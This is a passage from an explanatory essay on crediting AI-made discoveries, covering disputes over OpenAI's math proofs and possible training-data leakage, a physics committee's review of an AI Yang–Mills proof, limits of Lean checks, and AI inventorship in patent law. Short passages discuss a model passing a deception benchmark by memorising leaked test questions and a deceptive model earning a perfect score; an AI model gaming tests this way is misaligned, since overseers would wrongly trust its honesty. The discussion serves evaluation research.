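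The letter had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, when the blog Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed and that a community can work together to interpret an AI's proof, as it does with very long human ones. That is a fair answer to the worry about understanding, but it doesn't address attribution. If interpreting a proof takes months, the company may be credited for that long before anyone finds the source of an idea in it.

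### Did the pair's work reach OpenAI's model?

Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." But the two mathematicians had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. An idea could have reached the model in several ways, and ruling out each one would require different evidence.

| Route | What OpenAI has said | What could rule it out |
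|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The agents could read a stored copy of the internet | Nothing in this case, since OpenAI's paper cites the earlier work |
| Instructions from staff | It didn't use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models | Every prompt with its date, including those that Codex wrote |
| Private drafts opened during the search | Neither researchers nor agents saw the pair's work | Complete agent logs, and a record of which files the agents could open |
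| Private drafts in the training data | It first said it couldn't exclude an indirect effect, then excluded part of it | An outside search of the training data, with the settings of both users' accounts |
| A rumour | A rumour prompted the whole effort | Staff messages from before the launch, which could show that the rumour didn't reveal the method |

OpenAI wrote that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's. In a press briefing described in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that the Euler proof used totally different means but the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. According to Live Science, Altman said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. Published papers are the simplest explanation for any resemblance, because two groups that both built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa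 would be likely to end up with similar proofs even if neither had seen the other's work.

The similarity is more suspicious the less likely the agents were to take this route without the pair's drafts. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the drafts reached the model, and that a model with the drafts would use a similar method 95% of the time. If a model with only the published papers would use a similar method 80% of the time, the similarity raises the chance that the drafts reached the model from 5% to 6%. If it would do so 5% of the time, that chance rises to 50%.

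Buckmaster's view is close to the second case. Almost nobody else was known to be working on the forced problem, and he doubts that a model would arrive at that direction in a few days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI replies that it assigned groups of agents to every version, including the forced ones. That explains why some agents considered a force, but not why they chose a particular construction. If OpenAI's work contained details otherwise found only in the pair's unpublished drafts, such as an unusual lemma or a mistake, that would be much stronger evidence of copying than a similar overall strategy.

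On direct access, Noam Brown of OpenAI said nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and the model had run on secure computers without live web access. He also said the company's monitors had previously run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents in this effort, which outsiders could check if they had complete logs.

Influence through training data is the hardest to rule out. In its announcement, OpenAI called this unlikely but wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the New York Times it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

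That period includes the breakthrough on August 15, so the denial covers the most important drafts if Buckmaster entered them. It doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts or the earlier months of the project. The denial may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it without seeing the records it is based on. Even a copy of the training data would show only whether the drafts were in it. To measure how much they contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the search, at enormous cost.

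Thom had raised the same question about Astra in August. Thom and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on extending the earlier research that the non-sofic proof drew on. After the announcement, Thom asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one line that this did not happen. After OpenAI's September statement about de-identified data, Thom concluded that the reply had covered only direct access and said that, in hindsight, it was dishonest.

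Thom has some grounds for suspicion. Most researchers favoured an approach based on quantum games, so it was surprising that Astra took Thom's instead. Thom also didn't switch off training on personal chats until June 29, so earlier chats were eligible for training. But the 2019 paper was public, and a model could have found the approach there. Thom doesn't claim to have proof and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

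A test with another company's model could help settle such cases. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports Alpöge's claim that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Claude had presumably not trained on Thom's chats with ChatGPT. If Claude reproduced the non-sofic group result, then a model can find the proof without those chats, though this wouldn't show that Astra did so. Because Alpöge works for a competitor, the test would be more convincing if outsiders repeated it.

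The rumour is the only non-public influence that OpenAI has confirmed. Knowing that somebody has solved a problem makes an expensive search look worthwhile, though it doesn't supply a proof. If the rumour had mentioned a smooth force, OpenAI would have known where to search. OpenAI's description of the rumour doesn't mention one, and its decision to cover all four versions suggests that the staff didn't know which would work. By OpenAI's own account, though, people were steering the agents throughout the week, while Buckmaster and Alpöge were both in contact with OpenAI employees. A full record would therefore have to include the staff's messages up to September 5 as well as the agents' logs.

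### Unpublished alignment ideas inside the laboratories' products

Alignment researchers are in a similar position to Buckmaster and Thom. They use ChatGPT, Codex and Claude to develop unpublished ideas, and the companies that sell these products work on the same problems. A laboratory with agents like those in Anthropic's August experiment can also develop a promising idea much faster than the person who thought of it.

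How well a draft is protected depends on the type of account. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes business products and its API by default. Opting out halfway through a project may be too late, because it doesn't remove earlier chats that were eligible (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats*, 2026).

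People may also read the drafts. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed on September 14 that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that there were hundreds of contractors, that they sometimes read whole conversations, and that one aim was to make ChatGPT flatter its users less. OpenAI hides usernames but admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

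Thom pointed out that removing a name doesn't protect an unpublished mathematical idea, as InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports. The same applies to a method for detecting lies. Borrowing would also be harder to prove in alignment, because the idea may be a loose suggestion about how to train or test a model, with no theorem to compare.

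Many alignment researchers would be glad if a laboratory adopted their ideas, even without credit. But data that leaks into training can spoil the research. Suppose a researcher uses a chatbot to write held-out questions for detecting deception, and the conversation enters the next model's training data. The model may then do well on the test because it has learned to recognise the questions. The researcher might never find out, and could report the result as evidence that the model is honest.

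Leaked ideas could also make two results look independent when they aren't. If an outside researcher and a laboratory's agents both conclude that a method makes models safer, but the agents got the idea from the researcher's chats, both studies may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Researchers can keep dated drafts to show what they knew and when, but only the laboratory has the records that would show whether its model had learned from their work.

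## The Yang–Mills committee: checking what an AI proof establishes

After the disputes of August and September, OpenAI tried another way of publishing. On October 26, 2026, it announced that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, and it left the release of the proof to a committee of five physicists. The committee accepted the proof but found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was too weak to support the announcement, and that the paper didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

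### What the proof shows

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use approximations and simulations to get answers from the theory, and these work well. 4 gravitons' blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that mathematicians weren't satisfied because nobody had shown that the exact theory behind these methods makes sense.

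The difficulty is visible in the formula for the average value of a measurable quantity $O$:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{1}{Z}\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,dA$$

Here $A$ is one possible state of the field throughout space and time, with time treated as a fourth dimension of space. $S(A)$ is a number that determines how much weight that state gets, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. The integral covers every possible state. Since the field has a value at each of infinitely many points, the integral has infinitely many variables, and such integrals often have no meaning. Physicists replace space and time with a finite grid, which gives an ordinary integral that a computer can estimate. Proving that the theory exists means, roughly, showing that a sensible theory remains when the grid becomes infinitely fine.

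OpenAI's model proved this for pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The pure theory contains only the particles that carry the force, such as the gluons of the strong nuclear force, and leaves out the quarks that gluons hold together.

Existence is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. The prize also requires a proof of the second half, the mass gap, which this proof leaves open. A mass gap is an energy $\Delta>0$ such that every state except empty space has at least that much energy. It would explain why the strong force barely extends beyond an atomic nucleus, even though the waves of the field have no mass in the classical equations, which implies that the force should reach as far as electromagnetism does.

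### What a Lean check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions, provided Lean itself works correctly. Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee. Even if Lean works perfectly, it can't check whether the definitions mean what readers think they mean.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. The code states that if $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

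Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded zero but accidentally required $a$ and $b$ to be equal. The theorem would then say only that $2a^n$ never equals $c^n$, which follows in a few lines from the fact that the $n$th root of 2 is irrational. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might conclude that it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

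Anyone who knows Lean could catch this by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding that statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of all the exceptional groups.

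The writer considers the existence of a proof to be by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. A proof is good evidence that the list leaves out no group, because the theorem would otherwise be false and could not be proved. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would become easier to prove, and a proof would not reveal the error.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main result. On October 6 OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see "Lean" beside a title may assume that the main result has been checked. Lean would still have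 helped with some of the other papers. A sign error led authors to retract three that had no Lean code.

Outsiders also have to be able to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the writer's computer ran out of memory compiling it. The writer could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

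The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because Mathlib already contained a short statement of it. After computer checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had full confidence in Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). Explaining the argument to other mathematicians remained a separate task.

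Yang–Mills theory had no such agreed statement. 4 gravitons' writer had seen the field as "a zoo of different assumptions", in which one person might think they had solved the problem while another found the solution totally unsatisfactory. Anyone offering a proof would have to convince people that it answered the right question.

### Five physicists and a theorem that was too weak

OpenAI approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross chose the rest of the team. Arthur Jaffe is a leading figure in putting such theories on a firm mathematical footing, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The other two, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are mathematically skilled physicists, according to 4 gravitons, whose writer knew of no direct connection between them and the problem.

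The post also calls the choice of Gross a fairly clear attempt to win approval from a leading theoretical physicist. Journal editors normally choose the referees, but here the company under review chose the committee's chair. That is a reason for caution, though the committee later published two findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so it wasn't simply lending the company its reputation.

The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), where Gross works, describes a larger task than pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had also announced the existence of quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and of "completions" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles. The committee began with the pure theory.

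In its second statement, on November 3, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). It was also comparing the Lean version with the informal proof written for people. The committee published a list of its rules and procedures with the statement and promised a full day's notice before releasing any of the model's work.

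In their fourth statement, on November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that the comparison showed the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The statement doesn't describe the weakness or the new tests, but an extreme example shows how a theorem can be too weak. Suppose the theorem were only that some quantum theory in four dimensions obeys the usual axioms. Mathematicians have known of such a theory for decades, in which particles pass through each other without interacting. A useful theorem has to connect the new theory to Yang and Mills's equations, for instance by requiring it to behave at very short distances as physicists' calculations predict. The committee found OpenAI's theorem only slightly too weak, so it came much closer than this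 example.

The model's construction seems to have been right, because it passed tests that OpenAI hadn't set. The fault was in the weaker theorem that OpenAI chose to represent it. Lean couldn't have found this fault, because that theorem was true and its proof was valid.

The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". OpenAI had received the same complaint about its sphere-packing proof in August. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the October 6 release, OpenAI had promised to improve citations in future releases.

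### The quarrel over withholding the proof

For the first two weeks, outsiders could read the announcement but not the proof. The strongest objection came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had asked some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. They take no payment for advising AI companies.

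On October 27, the day after the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted an extract from AGMAI's request for immediate release. The group argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version. That version was now complete, so the group saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

The committee released the proof in stages. On November 5, it hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, while another 1,147 pages would have to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). On November 9, it gave the promised notice and planned to put the Lean code online the next day, though part of the proof was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). The rest followed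 on November 25, which was 30 days after the announcement.

Douglas and colleagues defend the delay by saying that they should check any important claim they neither expected nor asked for before passing it on, whoever sends it. They also argue that the review was useful because they found the weak theorem and the missing credit, and so could publish the proof with an account of what it did and didn't establish. They compare a short, fixed delay to the few days for which arXiv moderators hold papers.

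The comparison with arXiv isn't very convincing, because arXiv's delay is much shorter and its moderators don't normally check whether a theorem is the right one. A bigger problem is that OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay only held back the evidence. If a review is meant to stop people from misunderstanding a result, it should finish before the publicity starts.

The two findings also support different kinds of review. A small group of experts was well placed to compare the theorem with the physics, and a rushed release might have let a slightly wrong claim spread. Finding neglected sources calls for as many readers as possible, because each knows a different part of the literature. In August, mathematicians identified the missing sources within days once they could read the proofs.

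Secrecy also made it harder to judge who was first. Ethan Sussman and Alpöge were working on the same problem with AI tools and had posted unfinished work online. OpenAI gave a rough timeline that put its own result earlier, but outsiders couldn't check what that result contained until OpenAI released the proof.

The committee eventually conceded that the group applying a policy of delay shouldn't also set it. Douglas and colleagues write that physicists should discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, the committee won't delay releases. On November 25 it published everything it still held from OpenAI exactly as received, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about.

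This seems better than secrecy or an unlabelled release, provided that people keep the labels when they pass the results on. The committee had assessed only OpenAI's first submission by then, so its approval of the pure theory doesn't extend to the claims about quarks and the Standard Model. The committee has also offered to look at proofs from other researchers, who can still publish them whenever they like.

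### "Raw research data"

In its October 26 announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". To turn them into scientific understanding, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result. According to DoNews's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the shepherds had to understand and verify the proof, write an explanation that people could follow, check its citations and decide how to release the material.

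The experts recommended a different release strategy for each of the three results announced that day. One result settled the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves spread out, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had published both the manuscript and the Lean code for this second result immediately, while outside experts were still examining them. Anyone could therefore compare the formal statement with the announced one, whereas only the committee could do so at first for Yang–Mills.

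OpenAI had also published the October 6 papers immediately, in a public repository. The repository included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which OpenAI hadn't given in August. The Association for Human Mathematics was still critical, calling the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM 2026). It objected to more than the timing, and wanted mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether.

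"Raw research data" is a fair description of a long proof that no person has understood yet. It fits a document that OpenAI announces as a discovery less well, because scientists don't usually announce a discovery before interpreting their data. The phrase also makes a missing citation sound like a normal omission for somebody else to fix. Finding the sources of a central idea is ordinarily the author's job, but under the shepherds' list of duties, much of it falls to outsiders. Douglas and colleagues took on the work but still counted the missing credit as a shortcoming of the submission.

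### From a theorem to a benchmark

In alignment research, a benchmark result corresponds to the formal theorem, and the property the benchmark is meant to measure corresponds to the announced discovery. If a laboratory cites a perfect score as evidence that its model no longer deceives users, a reviewer should ask whether a deceptive model could also get that score, as the committee had to ask whether OpenAI's theorem could be true of something other than Yang–Mills theory.

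The physicists had an easier task in one respect, because they knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be well enough to write stronger tests, and a proof that passes such a test has passed for good. Alignment researchers have no comparable definition of honesty, so a stricter benchmark is only a better proxy for it. They also can't assume that a model that passes today will behave the same way in a new situation. Reviewers can at least write their own tests, as the committee did, instead of relying on the one supplied by the company that made the claim.

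## Patent law: the DABUS cases and the test of conception

The mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's proofs could show that earlier ideas had not been credited, but mathematics has no rule for how much of an idea someone must supply to count as its source. Patent law has such a rule because the right to a patent starts with the inventor, and rival companies litigate over who that was. Since 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, has tested the rule by filing patent applications around the world that name an AI system as the inventor.

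### Thaler's applications

Thaler calls the system DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes two of the inventions, a beverage container based on fractal geometry and a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention. Thaler listed DABUS as the sole inventor and said that neither he nor anyone else met the usual criteria for inventorship.

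In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that only a human being can be an inventor. The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a person. The court wrote that it did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Can't Be an "Inventor" Under the U.S. Patent Act*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

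In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trademarks* (2023), Thaler also argued that he should get the patents because he owned the machine. The judges rejected both arguments. According to Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, nobody can derive a right to a British patent from an invention without a human inventor, and an application that doesn't identify a human inventor is treated as withdrawn.

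Thaler did better in Germany, where he asked for four things in order of preference. The Federal Court of Justice decided the case in *DABUS* (2024).

| What Thaler asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| DABUS as the inventor | Refused |
| No inventor at all | Refused |
| Thaler as the inventor, with a sentence in the description crediting the invention to DABUS | Refused |
| Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Allowed |

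The last two requests look almost the same, but the judges refused the third because a reader couldn't tell whether the sentence merely named a tool or denied that Thaler was the inventor. The wording they allowed names Thaler as the inventor and describes DABUS as the means he used. They considered the note about DABUS legally irrelevant, so it neither helped the application nor gave the patent office a reason to reject it.

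Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in its *Urteil vom 26. Juni 2025* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). It refused to accept DABUS or a blank space in place of an inventor's name, but told the patent office to continue examining the application with Thaler as the inventor. Thaler qualified because he had helped to supply the machine's data and train it, had received the finished solutions and had recognised that they were patentable, not merely because he owned it. Since naming himself was only his third choice, the court charged him five-sixths of the costs. Either side could appeal within 30 days.

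South Africa is the exception. As Jones Day notes, it granted a patent in 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. The patent office made the grant without a court ruling on whether a machine can invent. An Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision in April 2022.

Thaler has also lost a copyright case. On March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that AI systems can't hold copyright, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). Copyright has its own rules on human authorship, so the case didn't change who can be an inventor.

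### Whether DABUS invented anything

All these courts decided who could be named as the inventor on a patent application. None of them established that DABUS had come up with the container or the beacon on its own. In Britain nobody disputed Thaler's account, and IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) reports that the judges thought the patent office was right to take it at face value. The American judges didn't need to settle the question because the statute was enough to decide the case.

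The German and Swiss judges came closer to addressing the factual question. Germany's Federal Court of Justice wrote that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence. It concluded that applicants can always find a person to name as inventor, but left open whether owning the system is enough or whether that person must have trained it for the task, started the search or chosen among the results.

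In Switzerland, the patent office argued that DABUS couldn't have made the invention without further human help, but it didn't say what help was needed. Thaler cited his own paper as evidence that DABUS had worked without a user giving it a problem. The judges doubted this but left the question open, because Thaler had done enough to count as the inventor either way.

The rulings and the South African patent are therefore poor evidence of whether AI can invent. The rulings are also poor evidence of what Thaler did. DABUS's part in creating the container was the same in every application, but Thaler failed in Britain, where he maintained that there was no human inventor, and made progress in Germany, where he was willing to be named as the inventor as a last resort. The German patent office doesn't normally check whether the person named is the real inventor. It relies on the real inventor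 to object if the name is wrong, which a machine can't do.

### Conception and the AZT draft

American courts identify the inventor by asking who *conceived* the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, as people will later use it. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), about the AIDS drug AZT. The outcome depended on what five researchers at the company had in mind in early February 1985.

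| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 1984 | A company researcher selects AZT and other compounds for tests against two mouse viruses |
| December 5, 1984 | After good results, the five researchers discuss patenting AZT as a treatment for AIDS |
| February 4, 1985 | The company sends AZT to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as "Compound S", for testing against live HIV |
| February 6, 1985 | The company has a draft patent application, with doses and instructions for treating patients |
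| February 20, 1985 | An NIH scientist reports by telephone that Compound S works against HIV |
| March 16, 1985 | The company files its application in Britain |

Two generic drug makers, Barr and Novopharm, later wanted to sell AZT. They argued that the company had only hoped the drug would work until NIH tested it, so the NIH scientists were inventors too. This mattered to Barr because it had a licence from the US government, which would have held the NIH scientists' share of the patents.

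The judges rejected the argument for five of the six patents. An inventor has to have a specific solution in mind, not just a goal or a research plan, but doesn't have to know that it will work. Finding out whether it works is a later stage called *reduction to practice*. The NIH scientists had used considerable skill and their own cell line, but they had confirmed someone else's idea.

Since nobody can inspect a past state of mind, courts want corroborating evidence, preferably a document from the time that would let a skilled person make the invention. The draft was such a document. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a specialist could have followed it, and its doses matched those that regulators later approved. The judges added that the draft wasn't itself the conception, which "occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper".

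A dated draft isn't always enough to prove conception. If later experiments fail and the inventor keeps changing the idea, the idea wasn't yet definite, and a successful experiment may be the first proof of conception. In a case about a human gene, the inventors had a plan for finding the gene but hadn't conceived it, because they didn't know its sequence. The NIH tests, by contrast, were brief and changed nothing in the draft. The judges thought the lower court had ruled too early on the sixth patent, which covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of certain white blood cells.

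This exception matters for methods found by trial and error, as many were in Anthropic's August experiment. If an agent starts with a rough idea and revises it through dozens of scored attempts, the first proposal may not describe the winning method. A record would have to include the revisions to show when somebody had the winning idea.

### The Pannu factors and the February 2024 guidance

Several people can share one invention. Since a 1998 case called *Pannu v. Iolab*, each joint inventor has had to meet three conditions, known as the Pannu factors:

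1. The person contributed significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. The person did more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The mention of reduction to practice covers the unusual cases where conception and a successful experiment happen together. Testing or building someone else's idea does not by itself make someone an inventor.

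In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which applied these factors to people who work with AI. Even someone who had worked alone with an AI system had to meet all three. The AI couldn't be a joint inventor, but examiners were to judge the person's contribution roughly as if the AI were one. The USPTO acknowledged that an AI system might do things that would count as inventorship if a human did them.

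The guidance gave examples of what would count.

| What the person did | Is that person an inventor? |
|---|---|
| Gave the AI a problem or a general goal | Not on that basis alone |
| Built a prompt around a specific problem to draw out a particular solution | Possibly |
| Recognised that the AI's output was an invention | Not necessarily, especially if its value was obvious |
| Changed the output significantly | Possibly |
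| Designed or trained the AI to solve that specific problem | Possibly |
| Owned or supervised the AI | Not on that basis alone |

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck argued that the whole company had achieved its mathematical results, and the row on training bears on that argument. Under this test, training a general-purpose model wouldn't make anyone an inventor of what it later produced. To qualify, people would have had to train it with the particular problem in mind. Even then, the inventors would be individuals, because a company can't be an inventor.

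Examiners had to apply the test to each of a patent's *claims*, the numbered statements that define what it covers. Someone who improved one part of a machine's design might be an inventor of a claim that included the improvement but not of a broader claim without it. Crediting people claim by claim is more informative than a byline, which credits everyone listed with the entire paper.

In the guidance, the USPTO also reminded applicants of their duty to disclose anything that undermines their right to a patent. This could include evidence that an AI made a contribution attributed to a named inventor. The USPTO expected applicants would rarely have to submit such evidence, but an examiner with reasonable doubts could ask for more information.

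### The November 2025 guidance

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of the earlier document. The USPTO now holds that the Pannu factors apply only between people. When one person works with an AI, the question of joint inventorship does not arise, so the examiner applies the ordinary test of whether that person conceived the invention. The USPTO treats AI systems as tools of the human inventor, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even though they may "provide services and generate ideas".

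Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call this a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law hasn't changed, since both documents interpret the same court decisions. In their view, a new administration has just told examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. Rich and Borella are right about the law. The 2024 document stated that it didn't have the force of law, and a court could disagree with either version.

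The new test is worded more strictly than the old one. In 2024, a person working alone had to make a significant contribution to the invention. Now that person must have conceived it, with every element of the claimed invention so clear in their mind that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out. In practice, the new test is probably easier to pass, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on the application are the true inventors and no longer tells examiners to look for signs that an AI did the work.

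Calling an AI agent a tool also leaves open whether its user is the inventor, even though it rules out the agent. The USPTO cites old cases in which inventors took information from books and conversations with experts without losing their rights, as Samuel Morse did when inventing the telegraph. But Morse still had to work out the invention, and if an expert had given him a complete design, the expert would have been the inventor. An AI agent can provide a complete design, which a database doesn't usually do.

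### When nobody conceived the invention

If an agent supplies the whole idea, there may be no inventor. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant had to amend or cancel any claim to which no person had contributed significantly, and couldn't solve the problem by naming somebody else. The 2025 guidance has no instruction for this case. The result should still be that nobody can validly patent the invention, because the law requires a human inventor and the ordinary test would not identify one.

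An application might succeed anyway, since the USPTO accepts the inventors named on the form unless it has reason to doubt them. The dispute would come later, when someone wanted to use the invention without paying and demanded the logs. Barr and Novopharm attacked the AZT patents in much the same way, years after the research. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, proposes that buyers treat uncertainty about who contributed what as a separate risk when they value AI-assisted inventions, which would make a reliable record of who had the idea financially valuable.

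The loss of a patent on an alignment method would have mixed effects. If the developer published the method, other laboratories could use it without a licence, which would be good for safety. But a company that couldn't get a patent would have more reason to keep the method secret, and then outsiders couldn't check it.

### A vague direction and a complete training method

In a hypothetical case, a researcher tells an agent to look into giving some training examples more weight than others, one of the research directions in Anthropic's April experiment. The agent returns a complete training method, specifying which signals to calculate, how to combine them, which examples to keep and how to train on them. The researcher applies for a patent as the sole inventor, and the method meets every other requirement for a patent. No court has decided a case like this, so the answers that follow are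 inferences from the two guidance documents.

| What the researcher did | Inventor under the 2024 test? | Inventor under the 2025 test? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the vague direction | Very probably not | Probably not |
| Gave the direction, then redesigned the method | Probably, for claims that include the redesign | Probably, for the redesigned method |
| Gave the direction, then recognised that the method worked | Probably not | Probably not |

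The researcher had only the vague direction, which was a research plan, and under the 2024 guidance a plan isn't conception. Weighting examples was also a familiar technique, so suggesting it comes close to explaining a well-known concept. An examiner who knew the facts should have rejected the claims.

Under the 2025 test, the researcher clearly hadn't conceived the method when writing the direction. The researcher might argue that they conceived it later, when they read the agent's output and could describe every step. That argument fails when the idea comes from another person, because learning about an invention isn't inventing it. It should also fail when the idea comes from an agent, but the guidance doesn't address that case. An applicant could argue that nobody can copy an invention from a tool.

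Now suppose the method works on chat data but fails on code, because it depends on guesses that the untrained model makes badly. The researcher works out why, replaces those guesses with a different signal and changes how the method combines the signals. This is probably a significant contribution under the 2024 test, though only to claims that include the new parts. A claim broad enough to cover the agent's original method would still have no inventor.

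Under the 2025 test, the answer is less certain. The researcher now has a definite idea of the complete revised method, and inventors may use ideas from other sources. But most of the elements still came from the agent, and a significant contribution is no longer enough for someone working alone. An examiner would probably accept the researcher as the inventor, but a court that took the wording literally might not, particularly if the redesign was small.

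In the last version, the researcher tests the agent's method on new data and finds that it works. The NIH scientists ran comparable tests on AZT, and that didn't make them inventors of the treatment. Under the 2024 guidance, a successful experiment could sometimes be a significant contribution, but here the agent's method was already complete and the test only confirmed that it worked.

The same researcher might succeed in Switzerland. The Federal Administrative Court noted that, according to most Swiss legal scholars, the inventor is the person who recognises an AI's output as a patentable invention. It found this view understandable, since patent law rewards the result and even accidental inventions qualify. But Thaler had also helped to train DABUS, so the court didn't have to decide whether recognition alone is enough.

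### What alignment research can borrow

Using the test of conception, alignment researchers can ask who wrote the earliest document from which a competent researcher could have carried out the method. This is a more precise question than who contributed most. The frozen papers from Anthropic's August experiment are such documents. For the winning method against deception, the agent's paper is better evidence of who had the idea than anyone's later recollection. The human proposal for a similar method is equally good evidence that its writer had that version of the idea.

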